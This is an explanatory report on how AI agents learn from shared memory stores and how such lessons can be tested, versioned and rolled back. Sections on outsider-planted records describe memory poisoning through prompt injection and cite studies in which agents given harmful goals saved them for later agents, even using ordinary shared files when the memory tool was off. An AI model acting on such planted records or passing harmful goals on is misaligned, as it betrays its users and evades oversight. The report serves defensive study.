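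It is less certain that refusals would decline with other memory systems than with other models. Zhao and colleagues tested only stored workflows and strategies. A product that mostly stores facts about a company's software would give the agent fewer of the instructions that seem to cause the decline. No experiment described here measured refusals in a commercial agent after months of real work, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether an unsafe influence returns after a developer removes it and the agent resumes learning.

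## Can an agent rely on records that someone else wrote?

An agent's store often holds records of work that the agent didn't do. When the support company switches to a newer model, that model inherits the old one's notes. If several agents share a store, each reads what the others wrote. And when an agent reads an email or a web page, it may save part of the text, so its memory can include an outsider's words.

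### Learning from another model's notes

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether two models could learn from feedback and then use each other's notes. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the shared memory service in the test. They used 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. For all but one task, a program determines success by comparing the final database with the correct one. The agent has to search for the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents.

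The feedback loop works as follows:

1. During the conversation, the agent can search both the policy documents and its memory store.
2. Afterwards, it learns whether it succeeded. In one version of the test, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure.
3. It reviews the conversation and writes a rule of the form "when the customer does this, do that". If it failed and has no correction, it may write only what to avoid. If it has one, a program rejects any rule that leaves out essential details.
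4. Spark stores the rule for later conversations. The model's weights never change.

Each agent started with an empty store and went through all 97 tasks four times. The researchers then froze the stores built with corrections and let each model read the other's. The table shows average success over four rounds.

| Memory | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Own store, told only success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
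| Own store, with corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished store | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Both models did better with the other's store than with no memory. Mistral did better on average with Sonnet's store than with its own, but part of this difference arises because the averages include the first round, when Mistral's own store was still filling up. In its fourth round with corrections, Mistral solved 23 tasks (23.7%). Sonnet solved 48 (49.5%) in its fourth round, far more than it averaged with Mistral's store.

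The researchers tested these stores on the same tasks the models had used to build them, and the rules written after failures copied the correct actions word for word. Tablan and colleagues argue that this is more than storing answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent must recognise that a rule applies. But the rules seem to have helped little with unfamiliar tasks. First-round success was about the same as with no memory, even though late in the round the store held rules from most of the other tasks. The experiment is good evidence that one model can apply another's solution to a recurring problem, provided the feedback is always right, as it was here.

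A store written by another model can also do harm. In the task-by-task results, Sonnet with Mistral's store solved 14 tasks that it had never solved alone, but failed every attempt at eight that it had solved alone at least once. It had solved six of those eight only once, so those failures could be bad luck. It had solved another in three of four attempts. Even that failure may not be due to Mistral's store, since on a different task Sonnet succeeded three times alone, never with its own store, and four times with Mistral's.

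### When a lesson suits only one model

The banking rules name exact actions, which either model can carry out. A lesson is more likely to fail when it depends on something its reader lacks. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Skill Transfer* using skills, here meaning packages of instructions and code that help an agent with a type of task. The skills they chose improved GPT-5.4's results on spreadsheets, financial documents and data analysis. But in six of eight tests on weaker models, the models did worse with the skills than with none. For example, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate on spreadsheet tasks fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

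The researchers compared trajectories and found that the strong model inspected files and verified its work even when the skill didn't mention these steps, while the weaker models skipped them. When the researchers added these steps to the spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4 mini rose to 51.5%. GPT-5.4 also improved, from 67.5% to at least 76.5%, apparently because it had been performing the steps inconsistently. This fix works only if the weaker model can carry out the steps once it reads them.

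A lesson can also correct a fault that the agent reading it doesn't have. For example, the context-clearing step helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.5. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that general procedures carried over between models, while workarounds for one model's habits could harm another.

In two studies, models did better with their own lessons than with another model's. In *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 57.1% on maths and programming problems without memory, 59.8% with lessons from its own attempts, and 55.0% with lessons from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. A small Llama model scored 41.7%, 45.6% and 36.3% respectively. Kim and colleagues found a smaller difference with general working habits, stored as insights. GPT-5 mini solved 51.5% of programming tasks without memory, 51.8% and 52.8% with insights from two other models,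 and 54.3% with its own.

The strongest model doesn't necessarily write the most useful records. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports that model-written skills lowered performance in 25% of pairings, and that a model's success at a task didn't predict how useful its lessons were. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' records led to 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills drawn from a single model's. Weaker models were the better sources, possibly because their records contain more mistakes to learn from.

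Chang and colleagues built a system that compares two models' attempts at the same problem and keeps only what distinguishes the better attempt from the worse one. This raised the small Qwen model's average to 71.6% and the Llama model's to 53.9%. Comparing several attempts by the same model produced most of that improvement for Qwen, which averaged 67.5%, but Llama averaged only 45.0%.

### What a new model inherits

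A company that upgrades its model has to decide what to do with the notes the old model wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, took notes on every history. Each model then answered questions using its own notes and the other model's.

| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
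|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen's score fell 13 points when it used Llama's notes instead of its own, and Llama's rose 10 points when it used Qwen's. In this test, which model wrote the notes mattered far more than whether a model read its own, because Llama's notes left out more of the facts. Averaging the two changes would hide this effect because they nearly cancel out. Both models did much worse with notes than with the full histories, from which they answered 71% and 91% of the questions correctly.

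When the models instead filled in records with fixed fields, such as a project's deadline, changing which model wrote them made a difference of about a tenth of a point. The researchers had designed the fields around the kinds of facts in the histories, so a company with less predictable needs might not do as well.

The full history also offers the best chance of restoring lost accuracy. No amount of rewriting the old notes brought the new model back to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, while Llama ran out of output space every time.

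Search can also break when the embedding model is upgraded, because embeddings from two versions aren't comparable, even when they contain the same number of values. In Goyal and Ray's test, recomputing every embedding with the newer version raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%. Recomputing only half of them raised it to 47.5%, and the program gave no error message.

### Many agents, one store

When agents share a store, permissions determine who can change it. Anthropic's hosted service gives a session read-write access unless the developer chooses read-only. If the developer does, the file system rejects any attempt to write, so this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

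Write access lets one agent's mistake reach all the others. Suppose the company has 50 support agents, each with a 1% chance of saving a wrong note about login failures in a given month. With separate stores, an average of half an agent has a wrong note. With a shared store, the chance that at least one agent saves one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

and all 50 can then read it, so the average number exposed is about 20. A correction reaches all 50 just as quickly, and more agents are in a position to notice the mistake.

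However, agreement between these agents is weak evidence. If twenty of them follow the same wrong note and each writes it up as a lesson, the store may seem to contain twenty confirmations. Spark treats a contribution that restates an existing rule as supporting evidence, which makes sense only if the contributor didn't learn the rule from the store.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends dividing memory by user, customer organisation, agent or session, and giving each agent access only to the parts it needs. This keeps a bad entry within one part. AWS also recommends checks for unauthorised changes, but these wouldn't catch a mistake by an agent that had permission to write.

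Dividing the store gives up some of the benefit of sharing, though experience from one job doesn't always help in another. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* found that a skill for handling PDF files improved results by 6 to 12 points in the professional role where it developed and lowered them by 5 to 7.5 points in another.

Sharing also puts private information at risk. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study that traced leaks to searches of a shared memory store, which returned one user's entries to another. Restricting searches by user would stop that, but a shared lesson can reveal private information without naming anyone. In an example from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), an agent learns a scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a research group's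 shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's answer reveals the scientist's unpublished research.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes sharing reusable experience while keeping each user's preferences separate, and says real deployments should require appropriate consent. The crystallography methods would be hard to classify because they are both useful to the whole group and secret. If private text gets into a store, Anthropic's service can erase it from old versions while keeping the record of who made each change. The company would still have to find any lessons that agents had derived from the text.

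### Records planted by outsiders

Agents regularly read text from people their owners have no reason to trust. Sometimes this text contains instructions meant for the agent, which is known as prompt injection. Without memory, the text's influence normally ends with the session. If the agent saves the text or a conclusion drawn from it, the agent may treat it as its own experience in a later session, when it can no longer see the original source.

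The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" in its top ten risks for agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry says the central problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward. The article cites a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, where a routine programming workflow could lead to a persistent prompt injection.

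*MemPoison* (2026) measured the effect of planted memories on ten agents with no defences. The agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly without planted memories, but when these were present, 55% to 67% of responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. A company that tested only ordinary tasks would therefore have missed the weakness. Entries from other agents or tool results did more damage than entries from users, so screening only users' messages would miss the more dangerous entries.

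Another agent can write a harmful record. The survey of memory security describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals, and the agents saved those goals for later agents to pursue, including agents running on other models. When the memory tool was switched off, some agents saved the goals in ordinary shared files.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories more freely helps agents on long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem. The technology site i-SCOOP recommends read-only access for anything an agent doesn't need to change, such as reference material and company standards. This protects the company's policies, but an agent that learns from its work still needs some memory it can write to.

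### Separating evidence from instruction

Another model's workaround, a colleague's mistake and a stranger's claim pose different problems, but an agent usually reads all three as plain statements in the same store, with the same apparent authority. Suppose a courier's delivery notice says that a customer has moved, and the support agent saves "the customer lives in Leeds". When the customer later asks for a replacement card, the agent may also change the address on her account, which she never requested. Even if the courier is right about the move, only the customer can authorise that change.

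*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user directly states a claim that an agent could later act on. In the other, the same claim comes from a source that can't authorise that action, such as a tool or a third party. Across 49 combinations of memory instructions and models, the systems saved 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, and in about two thirds of those cases the saved version implied more authority than its source had. In a separate test, agents given memories that overstated their source's authority in this way took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

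Better note-taking helps. When the researchers required models to save the claims, 55.8% of the unauthorised ones gained authority. That fell to 9.9% when the models also had to record who made each claim and whether the user had endorsed it. In a test of a complete system, storing an authority label with each memory reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. Success on authorised tasks was low and hardly changed (39.7% and 40.0%). The test assumed that attackers couldn't alter the record of where text came from.

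Some products already record where each memory came from. OpenClaw labels each memory as coming from the owner, the agent or an untrusted source, and keeps the label in database fields that the model can't change by writing text. The harness could then require the customer's approval before an agent acts on an untrusted entry. At the support desk, the courier's notice would stay in memory as evidence that the customer may have moved, and the agent could ask her about it.

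The same separation would change how an agent uses lessons. "Run the sync tool" would become "an earlier model ran the sync tool on 10 March, and the customer then got in", which leaves the new agent to judge whether its own case is similar. However, agents may ignore good advice more often, because they follow rules more reliably when the rules are worded as commands. Spark, by contrast, titles its main lessons "VERIFIED RULE", requires the agent to follow them or explain why they don't apply, and tells agents not to weaken them. That suited a test with perfect feedback, but with unreliable feedback the same instructions would make a wrong rule harder to correct.

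A label showing where a claim came from doesn't show whether the claim is true. A customer has the authority to give her own address but can still mistype it, and an untrusted web page may describe a software fault correctly. Merging records creates another problem, because a lesson drawn from ten trusted records and one untrusted page needs its own label. Giving it the most restrictive label is safe, but a single outside document could then cause everything an agent learned that day to be labeled untrusted.

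## How can experience be checked before an agent relies on it?

Knowing who wrote a lesson doesn't show whether following it helps. The support company can test a lesson before its agents use it, let an agent examine the evidence when it is about to act, and test the whole agent again before releasing an updated version. Developers often save lessons untested. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for agents to improve their own written skills. Three save an update without checking whether it improves performance, and one of those three saves any document that isn't empty and differs from the current version.

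### Testing a change on separate tasks

The most direct test compares the agent's results with and without a change, on tasks that played no part in writing it. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, apply this test to a skill, here a single document of 300 to 2,000 tokens that the agent reads before each task. They divide the available tasks into a set for writing the skill, a set for choosing between versions, and a set for measuring the final result. The system then repeats these steps:

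1. The agent attempts a batch of writing tasks, normally 40, with the current skill, and a program scores the attempts.
2. A second model reads the successes and failures in small groups and proposes additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The system applies at most four of these edits to make a candidate skill.
4. The agent attempts the choosing tasks with the candidate. The system keeps the candidate only if it scores higher than the current skill, so a tie isn't enough.
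5. If the candidate fails, the system records the edits and the drop in score, and the second model reads that record before it proposes more.

With GPT-5.5, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3 with the finished skill. That gain comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the test in step 4 contributed. The finished skills contained only one to four accepted edits, and the system logged each one so a person can trace it.

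The test needs a reliable grader and many tasks that the agent can repeat. Yang and colleagues used 39 household tasks to write the skill and 140 to choose between versions. The support company can't lock real customers out of their accounts to test a note, so it would have to rebuild old cases in a copy of its systems.

### A better average can hide new failures

Suppose the company does this with 100 old cases, and the agent solves 70 with its current notes. With rewritten notes, it solves 15 more but fails 12 that it used to solve. The total rises to 73, so SkillOpt's rule would accept the rewrite, even though the agent now fails 17% of the cases it used to solve.

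Luck can also raise a score. If an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 50 test tasks, and a developer tries ten edits that make no difference, the best of the ten will typically score about 80%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring edit will therefore tend to overrate it, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a stricter rule that deals with both problems. Let $w$ be the number of test tasks that the agent newly solves after an edit, and $\ell$ the number that it newly fails. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the number of new successes needed to make up for one new failure. SAGE then computes

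$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}\left(w+\ell,\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \ge w\right]$$

where $\text{Bin}(n, q)$ is the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. This is the chance that an edit with no real net benefit would look at least this good. SAGE accepts the edit only if $w$ is greater than $\lambda\ell$, $p$ is below a chosen level such as 5%, and the new failures don't exceed a set share of the tasks the agent could already solve.

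With $\lambda = 1$, the rewritten support notes have a $p$ of 0.35, so SAGE would reject them. Eight new successes and no new failures would give a $p$ of 0.004. If the developer counts a failure as twice as bad as a success is good, the same eight successes give a $p$ of 0.04, which is still just low enough to pass.

Wang and colleagues tested each rule with the same editing system on five benchmarks and four open models. After edits that SkillOpt's rule accepted, the agent failed between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks it had already solved. With SAGE, it failed at most 5.1%. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, but final scores were also higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations of benchmark and model, by 8.7 points on average. Rejecting more edits can raise the final score because later edits build on any bad edit that was accepted.

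The calculation requires a grader that marks each attempt pass or fail, and it limits the risk for only one edit at a time. If a developer tries 20 useless edits at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is accepted can reach 64%, assuming the results are independent.

### A useful lesson in the wrong place

A test covers only the kinds of task its developer thought to include. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, show what can go wrong with the kinds it leaves out. Their agent repairs nine kinds of fault in small programs, such as mistakes at the boundaries of a range or in the order of items. In each of 12 rounds, it works on one kind of fault, and a model proposes an instruction of up to 360 characters. To pass, the instruction must improve results on hidden tests for that kind of fault without clearly worsening results for any kind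 from an earlier round.

Eight runs began with boundary faults, and exactly one instruction passed in each. It always passed in the first round, when there were no earlier kinds of fault to test it on. It raised the agent's score on boundary faults by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score on four other kinds of fault by 0.12 to 0.46. In six of the eight runs, it made the agent worse overall.

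The researchers then recalculated the scores as if the agent had read each instruction only when it faced the kind of fault the instruction came from. The average score over the whole run was 0.713 when the agent read the instruction every time, 0.775 when it had no new instructions, and 0.816 when it read the instruction only for boundary faults. The instructions were the same in the first and last cases, so the difference between those two scores came entirely from where the agent used them.

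In 27 further runs with the faults in random order, separate storage for each kind of fault gave an average of 0.848, compared with 0.793 for no updates. The system accepted 63 instructions, and none lowered the agent's next score. But it never replaced an instruction it had already accepted, even though the same kinds of fault came back 17 times. A test this strict could keep an outdated instruction. A more lenient rule allowed 287 updates, 11 of which lowered the next score. The agent finished with 0.953 on a separate set of tasks under the lenient rule, compared with 0.862 under the strict one. The lenient rule is the better choice if a temporary setback does little harm, which may be true of draft code but not of customers' accounts.

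These runs also depended on knowing what kind of fault each program had. When software had to guess the kind of fault, the average fell from 0.848 to 0.810. With a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, separate storage made no clear difference (0.914, compared with 0.909 for no updates), perhaps because that model could already repair most of the programs. At the support desk, the company would need labels such as "login" and "billing", and it may not be clear from a customer's first message which one applies.

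### Practising before the first customer

A newly installed agent has no past tasks to learn from or test on. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) has it practise first. One model invents tasks, the agent attempts them in the software it will be using, and a validator model rates from 1 to 5 how feasible each task was with the available tools and data. Only attempts at feasible tasks can produce lessons, but these include failed attempts, which can still be informative.

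This filter greatly improved the agent's results in AppWorld's simulated apps. The agent solved 69.6% of tasks without memory, 47.8% with lessons from unfiltered practice, and 78.2% with the validator, which rejected only about a quarter of the invented tasks. It solved 83.7% when the system also tracked which tools the agent had practised with and what data the apps contained. On a benchmark of function calls, where fewer of the invented tasks were impossible, the validator raised the score only from 59.5% to 62.0%.

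The validator checks the practice but not the lessons drawn from it, so a mistaken lesson from a feasible task can still enter the store. PREPING also needs a safe place to practise. The support company could let its agent practise on a copy of the company's systems with invented customers, although some lessons learned there might fail in the real systems.

### Removing lessons that don't help

A company can also keep judging a lesson after the agent has started to use it. ReMe, the system that Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, counts how often the agent retrieves each lesson ($f$) and how many of those tasks succeed ($u$). It deletes the lesson if

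$$f \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{u}{f} \le 0.5$$

ReMe draws lessons from successful attempts. After a failure, the agent writes down what to do differently and retries the task up to three times, and ReMe saves the advice only if a retry succeeds. This tests the advice only on the task it came from, and it works only if the agent can restart that task.

Cao and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on 150 function-calling tasks. The agent succeeded 40.3% of the time without memory, 40.8% when it saved lessons from every attempt, and 44.3% when it saved lessons only from successes. Adding retries after failures raised this to 45.0%. Adding deletion raised the average only to 45.2%, but it increased the share of tasks solved at least once in four tries from 64.7% to 68.0%, or by about five tasks.

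The fixed threshold is questionable because it ignores how hard the tasks are. On AppWorld, the same small model succeeded only about 25% of the time even with ReMe. At that rate, if a lesson has no effect, there is about a 90% chance that at most two of its first five tasks succeed. Even a lesson that doubled the success rate from 20% to 40% would usually fall below the threshold. It would be fairer to compare the agent's results with each lesson to its results on similar tasks without it. The support company could get this baseline by withholding the lesson at random in a small share of harmless cases.

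Any such rule also needs a reliable record of whether each task succeeded, which a support desk may not have.

### Checking a lesson at the moment of use

Even a well-tested lesson can reach an agent in a situation that nobody tested. WikiTrace, the system that Lee and colleagues built, lets the agent look up where a lesson came from before acting on it. It keeps three linked layers for every past attempt:

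- the trajectory, unchanged
- a summary of the main decisions and why the attempt seems to have succeeded or failed
- up to three lessons, each stating what to do, when it applies, which attempt it came from and whether that attempt succeeded

WikiTrace never merges or rewrites lessons, so each one has a single source. When a new task arrives, the agent reads all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past tasks. It is instructed to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails. It can search the records but not change them.

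Checking a lesson against the attempts it came from can reveal that the lesson is wrong. In one example, an agent in a simulated household, using a different memory system called ExpeL, had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. A rule in its memory said that such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, so the agent turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done. It failed, though it could solve the same task without memory. In one of the attempts behind the rule, a pencil had lain beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. ExpeL's agent had no way to look at that attempt.

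Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with a version that had the same lessons but no access to their sources. The averages below cover eight sets of tasks. Regression again means failures on tasks the agent usually solved without memory, and gain means successes on tasks it usually failed.

| | Average score | Regression | Gain above reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (reruns) | 0 points |
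| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% | 27 points |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% | 35 points |

Both versions with lessons regressed less than the reruns, in which only chance could change the results, so the lessons made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already do.

A language model also judged what caused 355 failures on tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory. It attributed 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed. The table shows its counts for all five memory systems combined and for the two versions compared above.

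| Cause of the failure | All five systems | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The memory was right but didn't apply | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a suitable memory | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent overlooked a better memory | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

With access to sources, failures from wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. These are the mistakes that a source can reveal. Misuse of suitable lessons rose from two cases to six. Those counts are too small to mean much, but they show no sign that sources help prevent misuse.

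In the three text-based environments analysed, the agent opened a source in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. In 43% of the attempts where it opened a source, what it found changed its plan, usually by correcting a lesson. WikiTrace outperformed lessons alone by 8.3 points when the source changed the plan, and by 4.4 points when the source only confirmed the plan or went unused.

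The paper attributes the whole improvement over lessons alone to the sources, but only WikiTrace's prompt also describes situations in which a lesson may be unreliable. Even when the agent never opened a source, it did better with WikiTrace than with lessons alone and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Part of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent to be more sceptical, which needs only a change to the prompt. About half of the 3.2-point lead came from two sets of Minecraft crafting tasks, where scores varied a lot between trials.

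WikiTrace beat lessons alone on all eight sets of tasks and cost 17% more per task. With a second model, it averaged 92.7, compared with 90.9 for lessons alone and 71.2 for no memory. These tests used memories built from about 50 past attempts, so all the lessons fitted into the prompt. After a year at the support desk, the agent would have too many lessons to fit, and it would have to find the right one before checking it.

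A source also shows only what happened at the time, so a link from the March note to its trajectory wouldn't reveal the later change to the sync tool. For that, the agent would still need a validity date or a new check of the tool. Links also help with repairs. If the company finds that an agent misread a record in July, it can follow the links from that attempt to every lesson drawn from it. Once a model has merged lessons from many attempts, this works only if each merged lesson lists all its sources.

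### Why one safety test isn't enough

Companies usually test a model's safety before release and assume the result holds while people use it, which is reasonable if nothing changes. But a test of an agent with weights $\theta_n$ and memory $s_n$ is evidence about that combination, and the next update replaces at least one of them. The programming agent that lost nearly half its refusals after ordinary work would have passed a safety test on its first day.

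Frequent updates add up. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If a company updates its agent every five hours, as Cursor does, it will make 144 updates in 30 days, and the chance that at least one introduces a fault is

$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 76\%$$

A memory store can change after every conversation. A company that gives each customer's agent its own store is running thousands of slightly different agents and has tested none of them in their current state.

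A company can test how an agent changes as its memory grows by letting a copy serve 500 simulated customers, freezing the memory after every 100, and repeating the safety tests each time. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* similarly freezes an agent's skills at several points and tests each frozen version on separate tasks. A decline during the simulation would suggest that the update procedure itself may be unsafe. Finding no decline would be weaker evidence that it is safe, because real customers will bring cases that the simulation lacks.

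### Versions, regression tests and staged release

To test an agent properly, the company has to keep it from changing during the test. One way to do this is to have live agents read from a fixed store and write new notes to a separate one. The company then periodically, for example every week, merges the new notes into a copy of the fixed store, tests the result and releases it as a new version. Each version should include the weights, instructions, tools, harness and embedding model as well as the notes, because a change to any of them can alter what the agent does. However, with weekly releases, a fix discovered on Monday may not reach other agents until the following week.

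Before each release, the company can run the old and new versions on the same cases and count new successes and new failures separately. The cases should include harmful requests that the agent ought to refuse, questions that assume outdated facts, and ordinary repairs. The company must keep the cases out of the memory store, or the agent could pass by remembering the answers.

Even a good set of tests will miss rare faults. If an update makes an agent comply with one harmful request in 100, the agent still has a 37% chance of refusing all 100 such requests in a test. Staged release, in which a small share of users receives the new version first, can catch some of what the tests miss, but it takes time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one customer in 500, a company needs about 1,500 conversations with the new version. If it handles 1,000 conversations a day and sends 5%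 of them to the new version, that takes a month. A company that updates its agent weekly, or even every five hours, would not have enough time for this check.

The company also has to measure more than user approval during this period, since the users who first tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

### Going back to an earlier version

Undoing a weight update is simple if the developer has kept the old weights. If the update was a LoRA addition, the developer can just remove it. Restoring a memory store to its last sound version is just as easy technically, but it discards every good note written since then. A company may prefer to delete the bad notes one by one, and links to sources help with this. Restoring also requires a saved copy of the old version. Anthropic's hosted service guarantees old versions of a document for only 30 days, so a company that might discover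 a fault later should save its own copies.

Restoring agents to an earlier state doesn't undo the changes they made elsewhere. If they spent a week overwriting new email addresses with old ones, somebody still has to correct the accounts. The company should also set aside that week's records, because training on them or writing lessons from them could bring the fault back.

A partial rollback can create a combination that nobody has tested. If the company restores the old weights but keeps the current memory store, the old model will use notes that the new model wrote. It is safer to restore the weights and memory store from the same version, or to test the combination first.

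### What the EU and the FDA require

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning. A provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must take a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. If the provider later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. It exempts changes that come from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

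Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes this exception binding and requires the technical documentation to describe the changes. Under Article 15 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

These obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*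 reports the same dates. The National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among the regulated products. An agent that repairs customer accounts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission. Under the FDA's final guidance for devices that use AI, from December 2024, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission.

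Both approaches suit a model that its developer retrains on a schedule. A manufacturer can say in advance which data it will use, which test the new version must pass and what it will do if the version fails. It is harder to say in advance what an agent will write in its notes. A provider could limit a note's topics, its sources and the actions it may recommend, and require every note to pass a test before other agents can read it. It is unclear from the wording of Article 43(4) whether such limits would make the resulting changes "pre-determined". A provider that wants to avoid the question can keep the store read-only between assessed versions, but its agents will learn more slowly.
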